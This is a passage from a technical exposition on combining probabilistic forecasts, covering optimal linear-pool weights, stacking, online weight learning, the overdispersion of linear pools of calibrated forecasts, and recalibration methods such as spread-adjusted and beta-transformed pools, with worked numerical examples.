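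For example, suppose we add a forecast C to A and B, and C gave the three outcomes densities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2, which are the averages of A's and B's densities. Moving equal amounts of weight from A and B to C doesn't change the pool's score. Any weight on C from 0 to 5/6 is therefore optimal, provided A's weight is 7/12 minus half of C's and B gets the remainder.

Ties are also possible if there are more members than past outcomes. If there are at least two more, some change in the weights will always leave the pool's past densities the same, though the ban on negative weights may rule out that change. Tied weights can still produce different forecasts, because members that gave the same densities at the past outcomes may give different ones elsewhere.

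When two members are nearly identical, all weights give nearly the same score. By the formula for $L''$, the curvature of the score is the average squared relative gap between the two members' densities. If these typically differ by 1 per cent, the curvature is about 0.0001. If the best weight is between 0 and 1, moving to any other weight then lowers the average log score by at most about 0.00005, or 0.05 in total over a thousand outcomes. The problem still has one optimum, but the data give very little information about where it is.

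### Optimal prediction pools and Bayesian averaging

Geweke and Amisano call the linear pool with the highest log score the "optimal prediction pool" and contrast it with Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging is also a linear pool, but it weights each model by the posterior probability that the model is true. With equal prior probabilities, a model's weight is proportional to the product of the densities it assigned to past outcomes.

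If the three pairs of densities in the three-outcome example keep recurring, the best weight on A stays at 0.583 however long the record becomes. In each round of three outcomes, the product of A's densities is 0.008 and that of B's is 0.006, so the posterior odds on A grow by a factor of 4/3. The Bayesian weight on A is 0.57 after one round, 0.95 after ten and 0.9998 after thirty. It approaches 1 even though A alone scores −1.609 per outcome and the best pool scores −1.532.

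*Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) states a standard lemma that a pool with Bayesian weights, updated after every outcome, has a total log score at most $\log n$ below that of the best of its $n$ members. With two members, the shortfall is at most 0.69, however long the record is. After thirty rounds of the example, the Bayesian pool is almost exactly 0.69 behind A, but it is 7.6 behind the pool with a fixed weight of 0.583. The lemma only bounds the shortfall against the best single member, and the best pool can score much higher than that member.

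Geweke and Amisano prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal weights converge to a single limit as the number of observations grows. If one of the models is true, it gets all the weight in the limit. Otherwise, several models usually keep positive weights. The Bayesian weights, by contrast, concentrate on the one model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

Their S&P 500 application covers 7,324 daily returns from December 1976 to December 2005. Of the six models, t-GARCH, in which volatility changes from day to day and shocks have fat tails, did best on its own. Its total log score was 19 points higher than that of the next best, HMNM, which switches between hidden market states. If these totals were the exact log predictive likelihoods used in a Bayesian comparison, a 19-point difference would mean odds of about 180 million to one in favor of t-GARCH.

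The optimal pool nevertheless gave positive weights to three models. The second largest weight went to EGARCH, another changing-volatility model, which on its own had scored 232 points below t-GARCH. A stochastic-volatility model got zero weight, although it had scored only 143 points below t-GARCH. A model gets weight by assigning high densities to the outcomes on days when the other models assign low ones, and its total score does not measure this.

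The size of a weight is not a good guide to a model's value. HMNM had the smallest of the three positive weights, but removing it lowered the pool's score by 31 points. Removing t-GARCH, which had the largest weight, lowered it by only 16 points.

An example in the same paper shows that even the best-scoring member can have an optimal weight of zero. Three models give two outcomes densities of (0.4, 0.4), (0.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.1). The first has the highest total log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mix of the other two gives both outcomes a density of 0.55, and adding any of the first model would lower both densities.

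The weights in the main application were based on the full record, which no forecaster would have had at the time. Geweke and Amisano therefore recalculated them every day from past data alone. These weights changed substantially over the years, but the pool's total score was only 3 points below the full-record optimum and 48 points above t-GARCH. Equal weights on the three surviving models did almost as well as the optimum. The score is nearly flat around its maximum, so quite different weights can produce similar results.

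Statisticians outside economics know the same weight problem as stacking. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extend it to data without a natural time order. A model fitted to all the data has already used each outcome that it would be scored on, which favours models that overfit. They therefore score each outcome $y_i$ with the density that the model gives to it when fitted to all the other data. The weights maximise

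$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

where $N$ is the number of data points, $M_k$ is model $k$ and $y_{-i}$ is the data without $y_i$. Once we have calculated the densities they are fixed numbers, so this is again Hall and Mitchell's concave problem.

Because refitting every model $N$ times would be slow, Yao and colleagues fit each model once, draw parameter values from its posterior, and reweight the draws to approximate the posterior with each data point left out in turn. A few draws can have very large weights, so the method smooths the largest 20 per cent of the weights.

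They recommend stacking when none of the models is true, and they note that Bayesian averaging is also sensitive to vague priors. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1 and its prior has a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the model's forecasts, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10. Stacking avoids this problem because its weights depend only on the forecasts.

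### The CRPS and a quadratic programme

Finding the best weights for the linear pool is even simpler under the CRPS, because the average score is a quadratic function of the weights. Allen and colleagues prove this for every kernel score in their Proposition 2.

A kernel score has the form

$$S(F,y)=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\tfrac12k(y,y)-\mathbb{E}\,k(X,y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast and the kernel $k$ measures similarity between two values. For the CRPS, $k(x,x')=|x|+|x'|-|x-x'|$. A draw from the linear pool comes from member $j$ with probability $w_j$. The first term is therefore a sum of products $w_jw_l$, the last is linear in the weights, and the middle one does not depend on them. Finding the best weights means solving

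$$\min_w\ \tfrac12w^\top Aw+c^\top w\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf 1^\top w=1,\ \ w\ge0,$$

$$A_{jl}=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,k(X_{jt},X'_{lt}),\qquad c_j=-\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,k(X_{jt},y_t),$$

where $X_{jt}$ is a draw from member $j$'s forecast on occasion $t$ and $X'_{lt}$ is an independent draw from member $l$'s. The quadratic term is half a squared length in the space where Allen and colleagues place the forecasts, so it can't be negative for any $w$. The problem is therefore a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly.

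Take the members $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$ again, with past outcomes of 2, 2, 2 and −2. The programme has

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}11.62&0.13\\0.13&11.62\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}-3.27\\-9.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

At an optimum with two positive weights, the two entries of $Aw+c$ are equal. This gives $11.49\,(w_1-w_2)=-6.40$, so the weight on $N(2,1)$ is 0.779. Both this problem and the log score problem are convex, but the log score gives a weight of 0.750 for the same record.

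The size of the programme depends on the number of members, not on the length of the record. With ten members, $A$ has 55 distinct entries, whether it summarises fifty occasions or fifty thousand. Under the log score, each step of a search must go through the whole record again. Ties are also rarer under the CRPS, because it compares whole distributions. Two members that gave the same density to every past outcome tie under the log score, but under the CRPS they tie only if their distributions were the same on every occasion.

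The programme also applies when recent occasions count more heavily, or when outcomes are not single numbers. For example, replacing the absolute values in $k$ with distances gives the best weights under the energy score.

*Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026) gives another criterion with a single optimum. The method maximises an expected misclassification rate, which is higher when draws from the pool are harder to tell apart from draws from a target distribution. This rate is also concave in the weights. The paper contrasts it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends heavily on the tails of the two densities.

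### The logarithmic pool under the log score

The logarithmic pool's log score is concave in the weights, though this is less obvious because the pool's density contains a normalising integral that changes with them. The score on occasion $t$ is the weighted average of the members' log scores minus $\log Z_t(w)$, where $Z_t(w)$ is that integral for the members' densities $f_i$. The weighted average is linear in the weights. The second derivative of $\log Z_t$ in a direction $x$ is the variance of $\sum_ix_i\log f_i(z)$ when $z$ is drawn from the pool. A variance is never negative, so $\log Z_t$ is convex and the score is concave.

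Without the integral, the score would be linear in the weights, and it would always be best to put all the weight on the member with the best record. The integral improves the score of mixed weights. For $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, with weight $w$ on the second, $\log Z=-8w(1-w)$, which is zero at either end and lowest at equal weights.

In this example the logarithmic pool is $N(4w-2,1)$, so maximising its log score means minimising the sum of squared distances between $4w-2$ and the outcomes. For the outcomes 2, 2, 2 and −2, the best weight is 0.75, the same as when we combined only the means. More generally, if all the members are normal with the same variance, constant over time, the weights that maximise the logarithmic pool's log score solve the constrained least-squares problem for combining point forecasts.

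### A general rule, and learning the weights over time

Neyman and Roughgarden prove a concavity result for forecasts over a finite list of outcomes (Theorem 5.1). If a pool matches the score, meaning that it averages the score's slopes, then the pool's score is a concave function of the weights whichever outcome occurs.

The proof uses the pool's guarantee against the average. Let $p_v$ and $p_w$ be the matching pools with weights $v$ and $w$, and let $p_m$ be the pool with the intermediate weights $m=cv+(1-c)w$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Since the pool averages slopes,

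$$g(p_m)=c\,g(p_v)+(1-c)\,g(p_w),$$

so $p_m$ is also what we get by pooling the two forecasts $p_v$ and $p_w$ with weights $c$ and $1-c$. A matching pool never scores below the weighted average of its members, and therefore

$$s(p_m;j)\ \ge\ c\,s(p_v;j)+(1-c)\,s(p_w;j)$$

for every outcome $j$. This is the definition of concavity in the weights.

The argument extends to some pools that do not match the score. Combining two linear pools of the same members gives another linear pool, so the linear pool's guarantee under the log score also implies concavity in the weights. Where the guarantee fails, as in the earlier counterexamples with the spherical and quadratic scores, concavity fails too. The theorem implies that a forecaster who is unsure which of two sets of weights to use does at least as well, on every outcome, by averaging them as by choosing between them at random does on average.

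Concavity also lets a forecaster learn the weights as the outcomes arrive, using online gradient descent. After each outcome, the forecaster calculates the slope of the latest score with respect to each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises that score. If the step leaves the permitted set, the forecaster uses the nearest permitted weights instead. The step size after outcome $t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$.

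The measure of success is regret, the total score of the best fixed weights in hindsight minus the forecaster's own total. For $n$ members and a bounded score, Neyman and Roughgarden's Theorem 5.5 limits the regret after $T$ occasions to $3\sqrt n\,M\sqrt T$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the length of the slope vector $g$. This holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one an opponent chooses to maximize the regret.

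Under the quadratic score, which runs from −1 to 1, $M$ is 2. With three members the regret is at most $10.4\sqrt T$, or about 0.10 per occasion after ten thousand occasions and 0.01 after a million. This regret is measured against the best weighted pool, not just the best member, so in this respect the result is stronger than the Bayesian guarantee.

The log score has no lower bound, so the theorem does not cover the logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 occasions, and on the first the forecaster gives expert 1 at least half the weight. Expert 1 gives an event a probability of $e^{-100}$, expert 2 gives it one half, and the event happens. The logarithmic pool loses about 50 points or more, while expert 2 loses 0.69. If expert 2 then makes perfect forecasts on the other 99 occasions, the forecaster can never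 make up the difference.

The paper solves this by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so events to which they give tiny probabilities almost never happen. Under this assumption, a modified form of gradient descent has an expected regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$. The result still holds if the experts understate probabilities by at most a constant factor.

The linear pool needs no such assumption under the log score, because its density is at least each member's density times that member's weight. Vovk and Watkins showed in 1998 that a forecaster can learn the pool's weights with regret that grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

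## Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

The linear pool's best weights are easy to find, but if its calibrated members differ, the pool is overdispersed for any positive weights. A combined forecast should be narrower than the individual ones, because two forecasters with different information know more together than either knows alone. Averaging their densities instead makes the combined forecast wider.

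### Two forecasters with one signal each

Suppose the outcome is $Y=X_1+X_2+e$, where the three terms are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. Forecaster 1 sees only $X_1$ and forecaster 2 sees only $X_2$. The two terms each forecaster doesn't see have a total variance of 2, so forecaster $i$ correctly reports $N(X_i,2)$, and both forecasts are calibrated.

The equal-weight linear pool has mean $(X_1+X_2)/2$. Its variance is the members' average variance plus the spread of their means:

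$$2+\tfrac14(X_1-X_2)^2 .$$

Since $X_1-X_2$ has variance 2, the pool's variance is 2.5 on average. The error of the pool's mean is

$$Y-\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}=\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}+e,$$

which has variance $0.5+1=1.5$. The pool's average stated variance is therefore two thirds larger than the variance of its errors. Averaging the means cancels part of the members' errors, which lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5, but averaging the densities raises the stated variance by the same 0.5.

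| Forecast | Average stated variance | Error variance of the mean | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member, $N(X_i,2)$ | 2 | 2 | −1.77 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.69 |
| Pool's mean with the right variance, $N\big(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2},1.5\big)$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.62 |
| Forecast from both signals, $N(X_1+X_2,1)$ | 1 | 1 | −1.42 |

Anyone who has both forecasts can compute the last row, because each forecast's mean reveals its signal, but no weighted average of $N(X_1,2)$ and $N(X_2,2)$ produces it.

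Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, analyse this example with signals that may be correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the excess is even larger, with the pool's average variance at 2.31 and its error variance at 1.19. At 0.95, when the forecasters know almost the same thing, the average variance is 1.19 and the error variance is 1.00.

### The proof

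Gneiting and Ranjan prove the general result (Theorem 3.1) using the variance of the PIT. For any number of members that are not always identical, with positive weights that sum to one, the pool's PIT variance is at most the largest PIT variance among its members. It is strictly smaller if the members are regular, meaning that each member's PIT ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1. If regular members each have a PIT variance of exactly 1/12, the pool's PIT variance is therefore below 1/12, so the pool is overdispersed.

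The proof is short. Let $Z_i=F_i(Y)$ be the PIT of member $i$. The pool's CDF is the weighted average of the members' CDFs, so its PIT is $Z=\sum_i w_iZ_i$, and

$$\operatorname{var}(Z)=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\operatorname{cov}(Z_i,Z_j)\ \le\ \max_i\operatorname{var}(Z_i).$$

The inequality holds because no covariance exceeds the largest variance and the products $w_iw_j$ sum to one. Equality requires every pair of PITs to be perfectly correlated, so that $Z_i=aZ_j+b$ with $a>0$. If both range over the whole unit interval, then $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the two members always have the same PIT. The inequality is therefore strict if the members' PITs sometimes differ. Different forecasts can have equal PITs on every occasion, but only in contrived cases.

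In the two-signal example, the members' PITs have a correlation of 0.48. The pool's PIT has a variance of 0.062, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast.

Hora proved in 2004, using Fourier analysis, that any non-trivial weighted average of two distinct calibrated densities is uncalibrated. Theorem 3.1 extends this to any number of members and to forecasts without densities, such as those for counts. It also assumes only neutral dispersion (a PIT variance of 1/12) and regularity, not full calibration, and it shows that the pool is too wide.

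Gneiting and Ranjan also show that when each member reports the correct distribution given what it knows, a linear pool with positive weights on all members is never the correct distribution given all their forecasts. The correct distribution would be calibrated, and by Theorem 3.1 the pool is not.

### Why the weights cannot correct it

For two neutrally dispersed members whose PITs have correlation $r$, the pool's PIT variance is

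$$\frac{1}{12}\Big[1-2w(1-w)(1-r)\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when one member has all the weight and is below 1 otherwise. In the two-signal example, a weight of 0.9 on one forecaster raises the PIT variance from 0.062 to 0.076. The pool is then closer to calibration, but it makes little use of the other signal.

If every member is too wide, the pool stays too wide even when some members are dropped. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example with outcomes from $N(0,1)$ and members $N(0,2)$, $N(0,3)$ and so on. Every member has a PIT variance below 1/12, and the pool's PIT variance cannot exceed the largest of these, so the pool is overdispersed for all weights.

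Fitting the weights to past scores can also make the pool's mean less accurate. Knüppel and Krüger simulate a version of the example in which $X_2$ has variance 1.5, so forecaster 2 knows more. The squared error of the combined mean is lowest with a weight of 0.4 on forecaster 1, but the linear pool's log score is best with a weight of 0.3. Moving weight towards forecaster 2 makes the mean slightly less accurate, but it also reduces the disagreement and therefore the excess width.

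### Twice the disagreement

Krüger's 2026 paper gives the size of the excess for every kernel score. It compares a forecast's actual score with its implied score, the score expected if outcomes followed the forecast. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if the two are equal on average, and underconfident if the actual score is better on average. The squared error of the forecast mean is a kernel score whose implied score is the forecast's variance.

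Proposition 6.9 in that paper states that a linear pool of realistic members with fixed weights is underconfident by exactly twice the expected disagreement $D$. One half of the argument is the identity from earlier, that the pool's actual score is the members' average score minus $D$. The other half concerns the implied score, which for a kernel score is half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Two draws from a pool sometimes come from different members, and this makes the pool's implied score the members' average implied score plus $D$. Realistic members have the same average implied and actual scores, $\bar S$, so

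$$\big(\bar S+\mathbb{E}[D]\big)-\big(\bar S-\mathbb{E}[D]\big)=2\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

In the two-signal example, the expected disagreement under squared error is 0.5. The pool's implied score is 2.5 and its actual score is 1.5, so the gap is twice the disagreement. Under the CRPS, each member's implied and actual scores are both 0.798, and the expected disagreement is 0.090. The pool's implied score is 0.888 and its actual score is 0.708, a gap of 0.179, which is also twice the disagreement apart from rounding.

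In Krüger's simulation with three signals and equally good forecasters, the members' variances average 3.5. The pool's variance averages 4.17, while the squared error of its mean averages only 2.83. Knüppel and Krüger had already proved that a pool's variance is, on average, at least as large as the squared error of its mean, assuming only that each member's variance is right on average.

The evidence from real forecasts is harder to interpret, because the members may not be realistic. Krüger pools ten forecasts of daily exchange rates against the US dollar, each of which uses the last 250 to 2,500 observations as its distribution. Over the 550 days to October 2025, the pools were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. Pooling can explain only a little of this underconfidence, so the members themselves may have been too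 wide. For the Canadian dollar, the worst member's CRPS was 0.1842 and the equal-weight pool's was 0.1824, so the disagreement was at most 0.0018 and contributed at most 0.0036 to the gap.

### A better score with worse calibration

Gneiting and Ranjan test the theorem in a simulation where the members are calibrated by construction. The outcome is

$$Y=X_0+X_1+X_2+1.1\,X_3+\epsilon,$$

and all five random terms are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. All three forecasters see $X_0$, which stands for public information, and forecaster $i$ also sees $X_i$. Each reports the correct normal distribution given what they see. Forecaster 3 has the most informative private signal and so the sharpest forecast, with a variance of 3 against 3.21 for the others.

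The linear pool's weights, chosen by log score on 500 simulated cases, are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.53. The pool is evaluated on another 500 cases.

| Forecast | PIT variance | Root mean variance | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.081 | 1.79 | −2.018 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.086 | 1.79 | −2.022 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |

The pool has a better log score than every member, although its PIT variance is far below 0.083 and each member's is close to 0.083. With these weights, the error of the pool's mean has a standard deviation of about 1.56, which is lower than any member's because the pool combines all three private signals. The pool's stated standard deviation of 1.94 is too large, which offsets some of this gain but not all of it. Recalibrated versions of the pool score higher still, at about −1.89.

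A linear pool can be wider than its members even when they are not exactly calibrated. In the same paper, Gneiting and Ranjan combine eight forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, two days ahead, over 559 days. The members were already somewhat too wide, with PIT variances from 0.067 to 0.074, and the pool was wider still, at 0.057. The pool's log score of −2.010 was nevertheless better than the best member's −2.041. For two models of daily S&P 500 returns, pooling made almost no difference to dispersion. The members' PIT variances were 0.081 and 0.078, and the pool's was 0.079.

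### When the extra width helps

The widening is useful when forecasters are overconfident, as they often are. If the members are not realistic, the gap between the pool's implied and actual scores is the members' average gap plus $2\,\mathbb{E}[D]$. Overconfident members have negative gaps, which the disagreement term can cancel.

Suppose the two forecasters in the first example understate their uncertainty and report $N(X_i,1)$ instead of $N(X_i,2)$. Each has a PIT variance of 0.116 and a U-shaped histogram. Their equal-weight pool has an average variance of $1+0.5=1.5$, which equals the variance of its errors, and its PIT variance is 0.085, close to the ideal 0.083. If the forecasters reported a variance below 1, the pool would still be too narrow on average.

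Whether pooling improves calibration therefore depends on how overconfident the members are and how much they disagree. Krüger applies the same reasoning to the choice between pools. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed that the quantile average tends to be less dispersed than the linear pool, which helps when the members are calibrated but can hurt when they are overconfident.

Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain the linear pool's success in practice, since members are often underdispersed. Weather ensembles are the extreme case because each run of the weather model gives a single number. As a density forecast, that number has no width, so all the variance in a pool of raw runs comes from differences between the runs.

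### Whether disagreement predicts uncertainty

The linear pool's variance rises when its members disagree. This would be useful if large disagreement coincided with large errors, even if the pool were too wide on average.

In the two-signal example, the disagreement between the members contains no information about the size of the pool's error. The disagreement depends only on $X_1-X_2$, and the error of the pool's mean depends only on $X_1+X_2$ and $e$. The sum and difference are independent because the signals are independent and normal with equal variances. If the signals are 0.1 and −0.1, the pool's variance is 2.01, and if they are 2 and −2, it is 6. Given only the gap between the members' means, the error variance is 1.5 in both cases.

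Knüppel and Krüger prove a more general version. If the members' means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased, and the weights minimise the squared error of the combined mean, then disagreement and the squared error are uncorrelated. These are strong assumptions, and the condition on the weights matters most in practice. If an accurate forecast and a poor one have equal weights, a large gap between them means that the poor forecast has pulled the combined mean away from the accurate one, so a large error is more likely. Disagreement then predicts errors, but only because the weights are wrong.

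Disagreement is more useful when forecasters report only point forecasts, because it can then indicate how uncertain they are. Knüppel and Krüger (2019) show this in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, an earlier version of the paper, assuming that a common factor scales all the uncertainty up and down over time. For similar, unbiased forecasters with equal weights, the correlation between disagreement and the average variance then approaches 1 as the number of forecasters grows. The correlation is low with few forecasters and a stable level of uncertainty. If the forecasters also report variances, the average variance already contains this information.

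Their remedy is the centred linear pool, which moves every member to the combined mean before averaging the densities. This removes the disagreement term, so the excess is $\mathbb{E}[D]$ instead of $2\,\mathbb{E}[D]$ when the member variances are unbiased. In the two-signal example the centred pool is $N\big(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2},2\big)$, which is still too wide, but its expected log score is −1.64, better than the linear pool's −1.69.

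The 2021 paper tests the pools on US inflation, combining two models with equal weights over 170 quarters from 1976 to 2018. One model builds on point forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other is purely statistical, with a slowly changing level and volatility. At a horizon of one quarter, the linear pool's log score was −1.391 and the centred pool's was −1.396, not a significant difference. The centred pool scored better at the four longer horizons, significantly so at three, four and five quarters. At five quarters, it scored −1.656, compared with −1.669 for the linear pool.

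The result at one quarter fits the theory about weights. The squared error was smallest with a weight of about 0.95 on the survey-based model, so equal weights were far from optimal, and disagreement helped to predict the errors. At five quarters, the best weight was about 0.6, and removing the disagreement hardly changed the correlation between the pool's variance and its squared errors. Both models also overstated their own variance at these two horizons, so the pool would have been too wide even without the variance that disagreement adds. The 2019 version adds an application to stock returns, in which the centred pool again outperformed the linear pool.

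### Skewness and heavy tails

A pool can be too wide in the middle and still understate the risk of extreme outcomes. Pauwels, Radchenko and Vasnev (2020), in *High Moment Constraints for Predictive Density Combination*, find that pooling skewed or heavy-tailed densities often reduces both skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are relative to the standard deviation).

One of their examples pools two t-distributions with five degrees of freedom. Each has variance 5/3 and kurtosis 9, and the weights are equal. If the members centre on −1 and 1, each lies a distance of 1 from the pool's mean, and the pool's kurtosis is

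$$\frac{9\,(5/3)^2+6\,(5/3)+1}{(5/3+1)^2}=\frac{36}{7.11}\approx 5.1 .$$

Disagreement increases the fourth moment in the numerator of the kurtosis, but it increases the squared variance in the denominator proportionally more. With centres at −5 and 1, the kurtosis falls to 1.7, below the normal distribution's 3. Skewness falls in the same way. Two members with variance 1 and skewness 1, centred on −1 and 1, give a pool with a skewness of 0.35.

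When pooling lowers kurtosis, it does so by increasing the standard deviation. The tails remain, because the pool's probability of an extreme outcome is the weighted average of the members' probabilities. Pooling can also raise kurtosis. An equal-weight pool of $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$ has a kurtosis of 4.1, although each member's is 3.

Pauwels and colleagues choose weights by log score, as Hall and Mitchell do, but add limits on the pool's moments. To allow for sampling error, the pool's kurtosis can fall below that of recent returns by at most about 2.6 standard errors, or about 0.8 with 250 days of data. The pool's skewness must have the same sign as that of recent returns and can be smaller in magnitude by at most 3.1 standard errors. These limits make the optimisation harder because the pool's moments are not linear in the weights.

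They apply the method to daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2020, with sixteen members that pair four volatility models with four error distributions (normal, Student-t, Laplace and skewed t). All the members have a mean of zero, so the pool loses kurtosis mainly by giving weight to thin-tailed members, not through disagreement about the centre. With weights fitted to 500 days at a time, kurtosis averaged 6.85 in the returns, 4.18 in the pool with ordinary log score weights, and 6.73 in the pool with both constraints. The constraints were less successful with skewness, which averaged −0.40 in the returns and −0.10 in the constrained pool.

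They then test the pools' 1 per cent Value-at-Risk, the level that the next day's return should fall below on one day in a hundred. The table gives the percentage of days on which the return fell below it, for four lengths of the sample used to fit the weights.

| Weights | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Log score, kurtosis constraint | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
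| Log score, both constraints | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The pool with ordinary log score weights understated the risk at every record length, and the equal-weight pool overstated it. With a 250-day record, the test covers about 3,750 days, so a correct forecast would have about 38 violations, with a standard deviation of about 6. There were 59 violations with log score weights, 41 with the kurtosis constraint alone, and 27 with equal weights.

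The kurtosis constraint alone was the most reliable choice, within 0.1 percentage points of the 1 per cent target at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 days. Pauwels and colleagues describe their weights as consistently the closest to the target, but that is true only at 250 and 1,000 days. Equal weights were closer at 500 days, and at 750 days a method that scores the pool mainly on its tail tied with the kurtosis constraint.

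The constraints also lower the average log score. With the score under ordinary log score weights scaled to 1, the pool with the kurtosis constraint scored 0.98 for the 250-day record, and the pool with both constraints scored 0.96.

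## Recalibrating the linear pool

Constraints on the weights can make a linear pool's tails more realistic, but if calibrated members differ, their pool is too wide for any choice of positive weights. Several methods therefore keep the weighted average and correct the resulting distribution. The simplest adds one parameter to rescale the members' widths, and the most elaborate updates the correction after every outcome.

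### Narrowing the members

Weather forecasters noticed in practice that their pools of roughly calibrated forecasts were too wide, and some of them narrowed the members before averaging. Gneiting and Ranjan generalise this correction and call it the spread-adjusted linear pool. Let $\mu_i$ now be the median of member $i$, and let $F_i^0$ be its CDF after we shift it to have a median of zero. The pool is

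$$G_c(y)=\sum_i w_i\,F_i^0\!\Big(\frac{y-\mu_i}{c}\Big).$$

The factor $c$ stretches or shrinks every member around its own median. For example, $c=0.8$ turns $N(1,4)$ into $N(1,2.56)$, and $c=1$ gives the linear pool. If the members are calibrated, $c$ should be below 1, but if they are too narrow, it may need to be 1 or more.

In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see one signal, the spread-adjusted pool has an average variance of $2c^2+0.5$. This equals the error variance of 1.5 when $c$ is 0.71, and the expected log score is then −1.67, against −1.69 for the linear pool. The expected log score is highest, at −1.65, when $c$ is about 0.8. A normal forecast with the same mean and the right variance does better, at −1.62, because the spread-adjusted pool's variance still depends on the gap between the two forecasts.

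The factor $c$ changes the members' widths but not their positions, which limits what it can correct. As $c$ approaches zero, each member concentrates at its median, and the PIT approaches the total weight of the members whose medians lie below the outcome. Suppose that outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ and that two equally weighted normal members have medians of −1 and 1. In the limit, the PIT is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16, so its variance is 0.079, below the 0.083 of a uniform PIT. Larger values of $c$ give smaller variances, so the pool is overdispersed for every $c$.

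Unequal weights would solve the problem in this example, but Gneiting and Ranjan's Theorem 3.7 gives a case where they do not. If all the members centre far above every likely outcome, the PIT is almost always below one half, whatever the weights and $c$. A quantity between 0 and 0.5 has a variance of at most 1/16, which is below 1/12.

### Transforming the pooled CDF

The beta-transformed linear pool applies its correction after the averaging. It passes the pooled CDF through the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

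$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_iF_i(y)\Big),\qquad g(y)=f(y)\;b_{\alpha,\beta}\big(F(y)\big).$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the linear pool's CDF and density, and $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ and $b_{\alpha,\beta}$ are those of the beta distribution. The transformation multiplies the pool's density at each point by a factor that depends only on the value of the pool's CDF at that point.

If both parameters are 1, the beta distribution is uniform and the pool does not change. Equal values above 1 narrow the pool and equal values below 1 widen it. With both at 1.5, the density rises by 27 per cent at the pool's median and falls by 45 per cent at its 5 per cent quantile. The probability below that quantile drops from 5 to 1.9 per cent. Unequal values shift the pool to one side. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the beta CDF is $u^2$, so the median moves up to the pool's original 71 per cent quantile.

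This extra freedom lets the beta-transformed pool reach neutral dispersion whenever the members are continuous and together cover the same range as the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan prove this by considering two extremes. If both parameters are equal and close to zero, the beta CDF is nearly flat at one half, so the PIT is almost always near 0.5 and its variance is near 0. If the parameters instead grow while the beta distribution's median stays at the value that the pooled CDF takes at the outcome's true median, the beta CDF approaches a step at that value. Half of the PIT values are then near 0 and half near 1, so the variance is near 1/4. The variance changes continuously with the parameters, so somewhere in between it equals 1/12, the neutral value. The 2011 version of the proof swaps the two limits, which does not affect the result. The argument works for any fixed positive weights, including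 equal ones.

Neutral dispersion is weaker than calibration, although Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, treat the theorem as a guarantee of calibration. A PIT histogram with two peaks can have a variance of 1/12, and a beta CDF cannot flatten it. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the outcome jumps up or down by 1 at random, and the forecasters do not anticipate these jumps. The beta transformation raised the average log score by only 0.001, while a more flexible one raised it by 0.048.

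*Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) replaces the single beta CDF with a mixture of beta CDFs, so the correction can be asymmetric or have several peaks. The beta-transformed pool is the special case with one component. In the Bayesian version, the number of components is not fixed in advance.

Cunen and colleagues propose a different formula with parameters that are easier to interpret. Their Gaussian pool converts each member's CDF to a standard normal quantile, averages these, subtracts a shift $m$ and divides by a scale $s$:

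$$G(y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(F_i(y))-m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. A scale below 1 narrows the forecast. In the two-signal example, equal weights with $m=0$ and $s=0.87$ give exactly $N\big(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2},1.5\big)$, the forecast that scores −1.62. The formula averages transformed CDFs, so the linear pool is not one of its special cases.

### Results on three data sets

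Gneiting and Ranjan test both corrections on the simulation, the Seattle temperature forecasts and the S&P 500 returns described earlier. They fit the parameters by log score on training data, and the table lists these parameters and the log scores on later or separate data.

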